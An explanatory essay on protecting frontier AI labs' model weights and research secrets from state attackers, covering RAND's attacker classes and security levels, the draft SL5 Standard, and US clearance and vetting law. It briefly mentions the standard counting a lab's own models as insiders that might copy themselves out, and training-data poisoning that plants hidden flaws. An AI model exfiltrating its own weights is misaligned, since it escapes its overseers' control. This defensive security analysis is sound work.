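# What state-level security for AI labs needs that private money cannot buy

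## What security against top state attackers means

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at least as capable as the best in existence. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, and most such labs are American. Their models are very expensive to make but cheap to copy, which attracts thieves, and the best-funded thieves work for governments. Security against top state attackers means protecting a lab's most valuable assets from a foreign intelligence service that has made them one of its top priorities and will spend years trying to get them. A large security budget buys some of that protection, but it is less clear whether it can buy all of it, because a lab may need some help that only a government can give.

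### What a lab has to protect

Most of the attention goes to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gave the field most of its vocabulary. It singled out the weights because they combine everything expensive about a model, namely computing power, data and engineering. Press and research estimates at the time put the training bill at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. He also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training starts, but RAND thinks he might infer it from the weights.

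Theft also removes the lab's control over how its model is used. A lab can refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers, but it can do neither for a copy running on someone else's machines. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a thief could strip a model's safeguards and distribute it widely, and a rival country that stole the model could erase a technological lead that may be years long.

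The know-how behind a model is harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, covers the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Weights take up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, whereas one overheard phone call may be enough to reveal a method. A state would want both. Stolen weights can be used at once, without further research. A stolen method can be used in every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to do so. A country with a large AI industry therefore gains far more from a stolen method than a poor country does.

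A state may also want to damage a lab's work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI systems that must withstand the strongest attackers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together lab security staff, government specialists and data-centre operators, published it in March 2026. The standard aims to keep a lab's critical assets intact and available as well as secret. An attacker who slips poisoned material into the training data could plant a hidden flaw in the finished model without stealing anything, so a lab that looked only for theft would not notice.

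The main concern is a lab close to automating its own AI research. At that point, a model's value lies less in what customers pay for it than in how fast it can help build its successor. A rival government has strong reasons to want such a model, or to stop anyone else from benefiting from one.

Chinese firms already appear eager to copy American models. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to put more than 151 million exchanges through its Claude models between May and July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Anthropic said the aim was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six China-based firms of similar campaigns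 that month, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These are accusations against companies, and distillation yields only an imitation, which is less than a thief would get by stealing the weights. Still, firms that go to this much trouble for an imitation would presumably want the weights too.

### Five classes of attacker

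How much protection these assets need depends on who might attack them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national-security officials and fourteen senior people at frontier labs, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a single operation, so one country can mount operations of several classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five definitions in 2026.

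| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems |
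| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human spying and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, with the same legal cover and interception |

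The $1 billion in the bottom row understates the attacker's resources, because it counts only what a state spends on this one operation, on top of the tools and access it already has. An intelligence service with a stock of undisclosed software flaws does not pay for them again each time it uses one. For this reason RAND warns against rating a system by the market price of breaking into it, though much of the security industry describes strength that way.

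The most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations at any time. OC4 operations are routine, and the leading countries can run more than 100 a year. A lab that is vulnerable to OC4 attacks could therefore lose its weights without being anyone's top priority, which makes its problem more pressing than the billion-dollar figure might suggest.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt the OC5 attacker for their draft SL5 Standard, which means an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. RAND's original 2024 study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The SL5 Standard also covers research secrets, sabotage and training data. It counts a lab's own AI models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, although the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at them.

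### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND then listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get at the weights, in nine groups. Four groups amount to hacking in the usual sense: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen or guessed credentials, undermining the access-control system, and going around it. A fifth holds attacks peculiar to AI, distillation among them. The other four reach well beyond the keyboard:

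- Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps, bridging into a network with no outside connection, or reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off (a TEMPEST attack).
- Physical access, which runs from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
- Supply chains, where the attacker tampers with equipment, software or services before they reach the lab.
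- Human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

A route made the list if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if a majority of experts thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to uses that have never become public. The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences. They rated eight of the 38 routes infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

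These scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and weak attackers, but they differed a good deal about what OC4 and OC5 can do. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks (which exploit physical traces such as emissions or timing) and about whether states hold large numbers of undisclosed software flaws. Public evidence cannot settle these disagreements. Many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of detected attacks will be too low.

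Strong defenses against one group of attacks don't make up for weak defenses against another. An engineer who takes a bribe can get around flawless software, and an attacker who finds a forgotten second copy of the weights can bypass almost every other defense.

### Five security levels

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The top three matter most here, and their wording repays attention.

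In RAND's scheme, an SL3 system "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", including famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", meaning the everyday work of good intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hackers. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the strongest of those institutions, a category RAND calls OC5. This is a weaker assurance than SL4's, because a reasonable person could argue that the defence works most of the time, but not that it probably does. No level in the scheme offers certainty against OC5.

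A level is a result. To each level RAND attached a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimated, with its experts' help, as the minimum for getting that result. The lists are cumulative and become demanding quickly:

- At SL3 a lab restricts who can touch the weights, runs a programme against insider threats and keeps two independent layers of security.
- At SL4 it stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, builds those protections into specialised hardware, and has four independent layers.
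- At SL5 it keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where a model is serving customers. It matches the protection that the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and it has eight independent layers.

The difference between level and benchmark matters when estimating costs. A lab could implement every measure on the SL5 list and still fall short of SL5 if the list is wrong, and nobody can be sure that it is right. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every existing attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most held views in between, but such wide disagreement means the benchmark is an informed guess.

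A lab's security level also depends on the asset being protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and methods, and note that a lab might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. A claim that a lab is at SL3 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the asset.

### Where the labs stand

The most specific recent claim is the Financial Times's December 2026 report that OpenAI and Anthropic sit at or just below SL3. The evidence is thin. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded. Second-hand accounts also differ on the rating, with Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, putting both labs below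 level 3. *Financial Times*, a summary by the Greek outlet newmoney, notes that the rating estimates resilience and does not indicate that anyone has stolen a model. It also cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two firms' security and thinks their protection falls well short of what sophisticated state attacks call for.

If the report is right, the shortfall is large, because SL3 is meant to stop an operation of ten professionals with a $1 million budget, while an OC5 operation has 1,000 people and $1 billion.

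The labs' own statements give limited help. In 2024 RAND found that their published safety policies, which tie protection to how dangerous a model is, had not yet set out concrete security plans. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that security commitments still varied between developers and that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. The labs are plainly worried, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described them recruiting from American spy agencies. It also quoted the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who said that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

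As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights, though there were reports of other breaches at AI companies. RAND counts one, arguably two, permanent leaks of a model that was among the best of its day, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither is a known case of state theft. This record is only mildly reassuring about the past, because a successful OC5 operation is the kind that stays secret. Heavy spending does not guarantee security either. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

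One way to measure the distance from SL3 to SL5 is in dollars. The dollar gap is how much more a lab would need to spend on security each year to reach a given level of protection. A hypothetical lab that spends $200 million a year and would need $500 million to hold SL4 has a dollar gap of $300 million.

The sum makes sense only if money can buy SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It also judged that a lab would probably need help from the national-security community to put every measure in place. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and their standard marks places where private effort may not be enough.

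## Which protections a rich firm can buy and which it cannot

Estimating a lab's security shortfall in dollars assumes that every missing protection is for sale. The test for each protection is whether a firm with unlimited money could get it without a government deciding to help.

A protection is beyond the reach of private money if a government can refuse it to a firm that has met every condition and offered to pay. Price doesn't matter for this test, so a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars counts as something a firm can buy, even if no lab could afford it today. Routine paperwork doesn't count as government help, since a firm that meets the published conditions for a building permit can expect to get one.

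Protections then fall into five kinds:

- Some are for sale now. Any firm can hire armed guards or disconnect a network from the internet.
- Some will be for sale after research and years of lead time. A firm can pay a chip maker to add security features, but it has to ask before the design is final and then wait for the chips.
- Some need official permission. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, certifies a top grade of encryption device called Type 1, and a private firm can't get one unless the government cooperates.
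- Some rest on secrets that only a state knows. An intelligence agency may have learned from a source abroad that a certain supplier works for a foreign service. A firm could inspect that supplier's parts for years without finding out.
- Some consist of acts that only a state may lawfully carry out, such as tapping a suspected spy's phone or arresting him.

Official permission, state secrets and legal powers are state inputs because a firm can get them only through a government's decision, knowledge or action, however much it offers to pay. Research is not a state input, because a lab may be unable to buy a certain chip this year at any price, but a government would have to wait for it too.

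A rich firm can hire former intelligence officers for their experience, but they must still keep the secrets they learned. It can try to become a government contractor, but the government chooses its contractors. Some protections that firms cannot buy now could become available later. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* mentions that the US government has held back some of its anti-tamper technology, which protects hardware against physical attack. If the government released it, chip makers could sell it.

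### RAND's SL5 measures

RAND's SL5 benchmark adds 17 measures to those listed for lower levels. RAND didn't sort them by who could supply them, so the sorting below is a judgement, and a few measures could go in two rows.

| Kind | Measures that SL5 adds |
|---|---|
| For sale now | A completely isolated network for the weights; more armed guards; a rule that nobody works on the system alone; frequent inspection of every device; microphones, antennae and ports physically removed; almost no outside connections; encryption keys that nobody can recover if lost; a team that hunts for unknown software flaws; security put ahead of keeping the service running |
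| For sale after research and lead time | Advanced defences against side-channel attacks; mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed; computing time that reveals nothing about the weights; eight independent layers of security |
| Needs official permission | None |
| Known only to a state | Which hardware and software suppliers to trust; the full specifications for protecting Top Secret information |
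| Lawful only for a state | Counterintelligence support for key staff, beyond what private advisers can do |

Thirteen of the 17 measures are in the first two rows, which means a firm with enough money and patience could get them. Only the state can supply the other four in full, but a lab can get part of each. It can write its own software, build rooms to the published part of the Top Secret rules and hire bodyguards.

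RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible partly because it knew of no sealed device that could hold an AI model's weights and run the model with no way to output the weights. RAND wants such devices for models that serve the public, which have to answer requests from outside. The idea comes from the hardware that guards the internet's most sensitive encryption keys. For training and research, a lab could instead keep its weights on an isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave in any form, so a thief would need 40 months to smuggle out two terabytes of weights. RAND left many questions about the sealed devices open, including how chips would share weights during training. A lab could pay for that research without asking anyone's permission.

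RAND also expected labs to need the national security community's help, but it never says for which measures. The detailed descriptions in its appendix give some clues, because five of the 17 SL5 entries call for help of this sort:

- For the sealed device's tamper-proof casing, RAND recommends guidance from national security agencies, since meeting the public standard may not be enough.
- For protection equal to that of Top Secret information, it tells labs to consult government bodies for the full specifications.
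- For software that a lab doesn't write itself, it wants an extremely reliable source, and gives the national security community as an example.
- For hardware, it suggests that the same community could supply a short list of trusted makers.
- For senior officials and staff with sensitive access, it wants counterintelligence support as well as bodyguards.

In the first four cases the government advises or recommends. RAND never requires official approval, and it states that the government need not accredit a lab's facilities. Similarly, under the SL4 list a lab should apply the controls in FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest set of security rules for ordinary cloud services, but it doesn't need the certificate. It should also monitor staff who have direct access to the weights, with help from counterintelligence agencies "if possible".

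The dependence on government looks slight on this evidence partly because RAND set out to list measures that AI organisations could carry out themselves, and put government action outside its scope. Such a list will contain few things that firms cannot do. The absence of security clearances from it, for instance, doesn't show whether a lab needs them. The dependence is also larger than the wording of the hardware entry suggests, because RAND's alternative to vetted suppliers is to develop the hardware in-house, and no lab is about to design and make all its own chips, network cards and cables.

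### The five streams of the SL5 Standard

In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues divided security work into five streams and tried to identify where private methods may not be enough in each.

| Stream | For sale now | After research and lead time | State inputs the draft names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; hard limits on how fast data can leave; two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites | Confidence that long-distance links can withstand a state | Type 1 encryption devices |
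| Physical | Rooms built to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules; shielded equipment racks; double-door entrances; alarms | Versions of those rules suited to AI data centres | Official accreditation of the rooms |
| Machine | AI chips with partial protections | AI chips that keep data safe even if the computer around them is compromised | None |
| Personnel | Background checks, interviews, monitoring, two people present at all times | Equivalent checks for foreign staff | Government involvement in vetting |
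| Supply chain | Inventories of suppliers; physical inspection of parts | Reliable detection of poisoned training data | The Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive chips |

Money can buy much of the protection in the network stream. Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in enclaves inside an already isolated network, with hardware that caps how much data can leave. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers between sites have to travel as encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites. That would be a severe restriction, but a lab can choose to accept it. The encryption devices between sites must pass a government-backed validation scheme, but the maker applies for the validation and any lab can buy the finished product.

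The authors worry more about some state inputs than others. They say that Type 1 devices "may be preferable" if the government cooperates, and that the Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components. Both sound like improvements on something a lab can already buy. The authors are less sure about accreditation. Their draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its rooms, but they list as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. They are most concerned about personnel. They consider SenL, their private vetting scheme, the closest a company can get to government clearances, but say labs may still need government involvement to match the OC5 attacker. They put this question first in their list of matters still to settle.

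Protection against poisoned training data is harder to classify under the five-way test. Thiergart and colleagues require labs to hold outside data in a separate staging area, screen it and pay for research, but they say the best available defences fail against sophisticated attackers and admit that success depends on breakthroughs that may not come. Grouping this protection with chips, which merely take years to make, is generous because a lab can buy the research but can't be sure of getting the result. It still isn't a state input, since nothing suggests that a government already has the answer.

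Both lists probably undercount what labs need from the state. RAND left government action out, and this first draft of the SL5 Standard covers only measures with long lead times. Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND study, wants American intelligence and military agencies to test the labs' systems by attacking them with state techniques that, he says, commercial testers cannot replicate. Neither list includes this. RAND asks only for testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services, whom a lab can hire.

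### What the experts' disagreement implies

The count of 13 measures out of 17 doesn't show how much protection each one provides. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones mattered most. If most of the protection against an OC5 attacker came from knowing which suppliers to distrust, a lab could buy nearly everything on the list and still be easy to steal from.

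The experts also disagreed about whether the lists work at all, and each position has different consequences for state inputs.

If the SL3 measures stop every attacker, as the most optimistic experts believe, labs need no state inputs. If the Financial Times is also right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, they would need to spend at most a little more to be safe. This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that eight routes of attack are open only to states, since the SL3 measures were not designed to close them. Those measures could still be enough if states seldom need these routes, or if good ordinary security blocks the steps that lead to them.

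If, instead, no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, SL5 is out of reach with or without government help. Spending on the SL5 list could still be worthwhile, since it would help against the OC4 operations that leading states run in large numbers. Government help would do more by acting against the attacker, for example by catching spies, than by hardening the lab. Supporters of this view can point to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached their victims through a supplier. The victims included the Pentagon and CISA, the US government's own cyber-defence agency, both of which have access to state inputs. But the attack gives little evidence on whether an isolated network guarded to Top Secret standards would have held.

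On the views in between, each protection lowers the odds of theft by an unknown amount, so lacking something only the state can provide leaves a weakness of unknown size. Nobody outside government can measure that weakness well, because the operations that would show which defences failed mostly stay secret.

Experts disagreed most about measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 list allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work directly with them on an isolated network and 100 to use a more restricted interface. Experts also disagreed about capping the rate at which systems holding the weights can send out data, which some thought very useful and nearly painless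 and others thought ineffective and crippling. The managers of any lab could adopt these measures without government help, and the main drawback would be slower research.

### What labs say they can do alone

Anthropic's promises have changed across its published policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on outside help.

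Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The policy opens with a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". For example, the company commits on its own to keep at least its "ASL-3" protections, a set of safeguards that includes security controls, once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It will only "strive to advance" the industry-wide recommendations, some of which were its own commitments in the old policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same structure.

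According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's announcement, one reason for the change was that the company might be unable to meet its higher safety levels on its own. The summary cites RAND's judgement on SL5 and mentions slow government action on AI safety and a political climate that favours competitiveness.

RAND's judgement is good evidence that no lab could reach SL5 in 2024. It doesn't show that a lab acting alone must stop well short of SL5, because most of the measures are things a lab can buy or develop. The appendix on competitors suggests another reason for caution about promises, which is that a company may be able to build a protection but not want to bear the cost while its rivals do without.

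Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a published list of goals, records that in April 2026 the company met its goal of launching "moonshot R&D" by choosing two projects and starting work on them. Anthropic can revise its goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't carry them out. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

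Even a strong security commitment may not cover the OC5 attacker. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, proposes that a stronger version of the ASL-4 standard should defend against "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks", which leaves out the attacker SL5 is meant to stop. A reader objected that AI could dramatically speed up AI research before the next standard applied, and that extreme security matters most at that point.

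The SL5 Task Force shares the worry about timing. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5 and that, on the present course, labs will probably not reach it before AI automates AI research. The draft standard's acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents.

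### The case that labs are simply underspending

A simpler explanation for weak security is that labs don't buy enough of what is already for sale. Nevo gives two reasons why profit-seeking companies would do this.

A lab has too little incentive to invest in security because it bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the measure saves it an average of $20 million a year, so a sensible finance director would reject it. If the same theft would cost the whole country $20 billion, the measure is worth $400 million a year. These figures are invented, but any large difference between private and public harm gives the same result. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, which costs the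 company nothing in peacetime. Secrecy weakens the incentive further, because customers can't punish a lab for a theft that nobody has noticed.

His second reason is competition. A lab that restricts access to its models, reviews every change to its code and bans phones from the building will probably do research more slowly. No lab would fall behind if they all did this, but one that does it alone loses ground, so each has a reason to wait. A lab can then honestly say that it can't act alone, although the obstacle has nothing to do with clearances or state secrets.

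The labs' published commitments fit this account, since no government was stopping Google DeepMind or OpenAI from promising more. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned SL2 security for models that substantially raised someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. That level would not stop organised criminals or a dishonest employee. Nevo found that OpenAI made no concrete security commitments, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

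RAND's SL4 list also includes measures that depend on hiring, engineering and management. RAND asks for a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking groups. It also wants the team to have a veto over product decisions, and strict checks on investors. A company doesn't need security clearances to give its security team a veto. If labs really are at or just below SL3, underspending probably explains most of the gap to SL4.

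The explanation is weaker at higher security levels. Neither subsidies nor restraint by rivals would let a lab search government records on a job applicant, learn which supplier a foreign service has compromised or tap a suspected spy's phone. Nevo doesn't think correcting the incentives would be enough, since he also wants intelligence agencies to share what they know about threats to AI systems. But some of the government help he proposes is a matter of money. He thinks a highly secure AI data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars and is unlikely to be built without government support. By the test used here, a firm could buy that, so a government that paid for it would be correcting an incentive rather than providing something only a state can.

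The two explanations also reinforce each other. A better firewall is worth less to a lab that can't tell whether one of its engineers works for a foreign intelligence service, because strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A lab that expects thieves to get in through a gap it cannot close has less reason to pay for closing the others. Labs might therefore spend more of their own money on security if the government supplied the protections they cannot buy. If the government withheld those protections, some of the labs' underspending would look reasonable.

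## Security clearances and the vetting of staff

An engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service already has the access that an outside attacker would have to steal. The US government's main protection against such people is the security clearance, an official finding that someone is eligible to see classified information. A lab that wants the same assurance about the people who handle its weights can't buy clearances for them, and the law stops it from running some of the checks that clearances require.

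### How a clearance works

The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes three levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The levels correspond to how much a leak would damage national security. Information about intelligence sources and methods carries further restrictions, and access to it usually requires at least a Top Secret clearance.

Only a federal agency can sponsor someone for a security clearance, and the government won't request or pay for an investigation until that person has been offered a position that needs one. Contractors' staff go through a similar process, but their employer submits the request and must first establish that access to classified information is essential to a government contract.

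To read a particular classified file, a clearance holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that the job requires that information, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement with the government.

The applicant fills in a questionnaire, the SF-86, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime. A newer form will eventually replace it.

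Investigators then check the answers. Most of them work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that handles about 95% of federal background investigations. They run automated searches of databases, including FBI and intelligence files that no private investigator can see, and interview people if the clearance level requires it. Some agencies also require a polygraph (lie-detector) test. ClearanceJobs (2026), a trade news site, reported that DCSA carried out about 426,400 Secret and 142,800 Top Secret investigations in the 2025 fiscal year.

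In the next step, adjudication, a government official weighs the findings against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and dishonesty. Doubts count against the applicant. The employer learns whether the person passed but doesn't get the investigators' file.

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. The government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every few years, but it now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of public and government records raise an alert if, for instance, someone is arrested. DCSA ended nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform across the government, still rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous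 vetting were late.

### Why a lab cannot apply for clearances

A company needs a facility clearance, which official rules call an "entity eligibility determination", before its staff can see classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* says a company "cannot apply" for its own. A government agency that awards contracts, or a company that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor it, and only when the sponsored company needs classified information to bid for or take part in a contract. Some operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants, can go through a separate programme at the Department of Homeland Security.

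A sponsored company then has to meet several conditions. Among other things, it must:

- exist under US law and be located in the United States;
- have a record of integrity in its business dealings;
- have a senior manager, a security officer and a head of its insider-threat programme who all hold clearances;
- be free of foreign ownership, control or influence that the government considers too risky.

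A frontier lab could probably meet most of these. Having foreign investors would take some extra work, but the rules allow it. If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution barring it from classified information may be enough. If it has a right to a seat but doesn't control the company, the government may accept a formal agreement that puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director.

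Only the state can grant a facility clearance. A well-run, entirely American company that offered to pay every cost could still be turned away for lack of a sponsor if no agency needed it to see classified information. It could also meet every other condition and be refused because officials judged that it posed an unacceptable risk.

Even a sponsored lab couldn't use clearances to vet everyone who handles its weights. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to request as few clearances as they need and forbids them from building up a "cache of cleared employees". Suppose 400 people at a lab can reach the weights of its best model, and a defence contract requires 40 of them to see classified information. The lab may request clearances for those 40. The other 360 might be more useful to a spy, but their work doesn't involve government secrets. US clearances protect information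 that the government has classified, and a lab's weights aren't classified merely because they are dangerous.

Labs can partly solve this problem by hiring people who held clearances in earlier jobs. Other things being equal, someone who passed a Top Secret investigation three years ago is a safer hire than someone who has never been investigated. But a lab without a sponsor can't renew the clearance and won't hear about later alerts on that person.

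### How long clearances take

DCSA gave industry representatives its latest processing times in 2026, and ClearanceJobs published them. The figures are averages for contractors' staff applying for the first time.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

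Adjudication takes longer than investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators wouldn't shorten the wait much. Total wait times are also far above the government's targets, which the Performance Accountability Council puts at 75 days for the highest-risk tier, including Top Secret.

These numbers look worse than older ones partly because DCSA changed its method. It used to report the fastest 90% of cases and now counts them all. For investigations in the highest-risk tier, the council's report gives 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new. The older figures were also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed from seven agencies were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait.

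Many people start work sooner than the totals suggest. The government can grant temporary eligibility for up to a year, or longer with approval, if nothing adverse has turned up. Non-citizens cannot receive it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people going through federal vetting can start before a final decision. That figure covers all kinds of federal vetting, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

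The government could probably handle clearance investigations for the labs. Investigating 5,000 lab employees at the Top Secret level would add 3.5% to the number of Top Secret investigations DCSA did in 2025. The backlog can still grow quickly. It fell from 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, as continuous-vetting alerts and requests from agencies piled up. A lab can plan around an eight-month wait, but planning won't solve the harder problem of lacking a sponsor.

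The facility clearance adds its own wait. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete and publishes no processing time. A company with good lawyers could avoid some of that delay.

### What private employers may not do or see

A lab that can't get clearances might try to run equivalent checks itself. US employment law limits how far it can go.

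The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting that staff or applicants take a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take one if it reasonably suspects them and they had access to what was lost. The employer can't dismiss someone on the result alone. Firms that supply guards for sites important to national security may test applicants for those jobs, so a lab's guards might have to take a test that the lab can't require of its researchers.

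The act also has a national defence exemption, which lets federal agencies polygraph the employees of defence and intelligence contractors, and of other contractors whose work involves Top Secret information, as part of the agencies' intelligence or counterintelligence work. Contractors still can't run the tests themselves, so a lab that signed a classified contract could have its staff polygraphed only if an agency chose to do it.

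Immigration law also restricts hiring by citizenship. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers with more than three staff may not prefer citizens over other protected workers, including refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents (green-card holders). A lab that decided on its own to give only citizens access to its weights would probably be breaking the law. The ban doesn't apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship, so a lab with a classified contract may be able to apply the same rule legally.

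People on temporary work visas don't have this protection against citizenship discrimination, so a lab could more easily turn them away for sensitive jobs. But a policy aimed at one nationality could still violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by national origin. Title VII makes an exception for jobs with national security requirements, but only if the requirements come from a government programme under a statute or executive order.

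The largest gap in private vetting is access to records. Private employers have no general right to search the FBI's criminal-history files, though Congress and the states have opened those files for particular kinds of work, such as banking and childcare. Other employers usually hire a screening company to search court records. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the employer needs the applicant's written permission and must show the applicant the report before rejecting him because of it. This kind of search will probably find a criminal conviction in an American court, but it won't find an FBI suspicion that never led to a charge, or the applicant's name in an intercepted message between foreign intelligence officers.

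An applicant's false history is harder for a lab to detect than for the government. Suppose a foreign intelligence service prepares an engineer with real degrees and a clean record for a job at a lab. A screening company would confirm both. An intelligence agency might know that the laboratory where the engineer spent two years belongs to a foreign military. Only a search of that agency's files would reveal the engineer's connection to that military, and a lab can't buy such a search.

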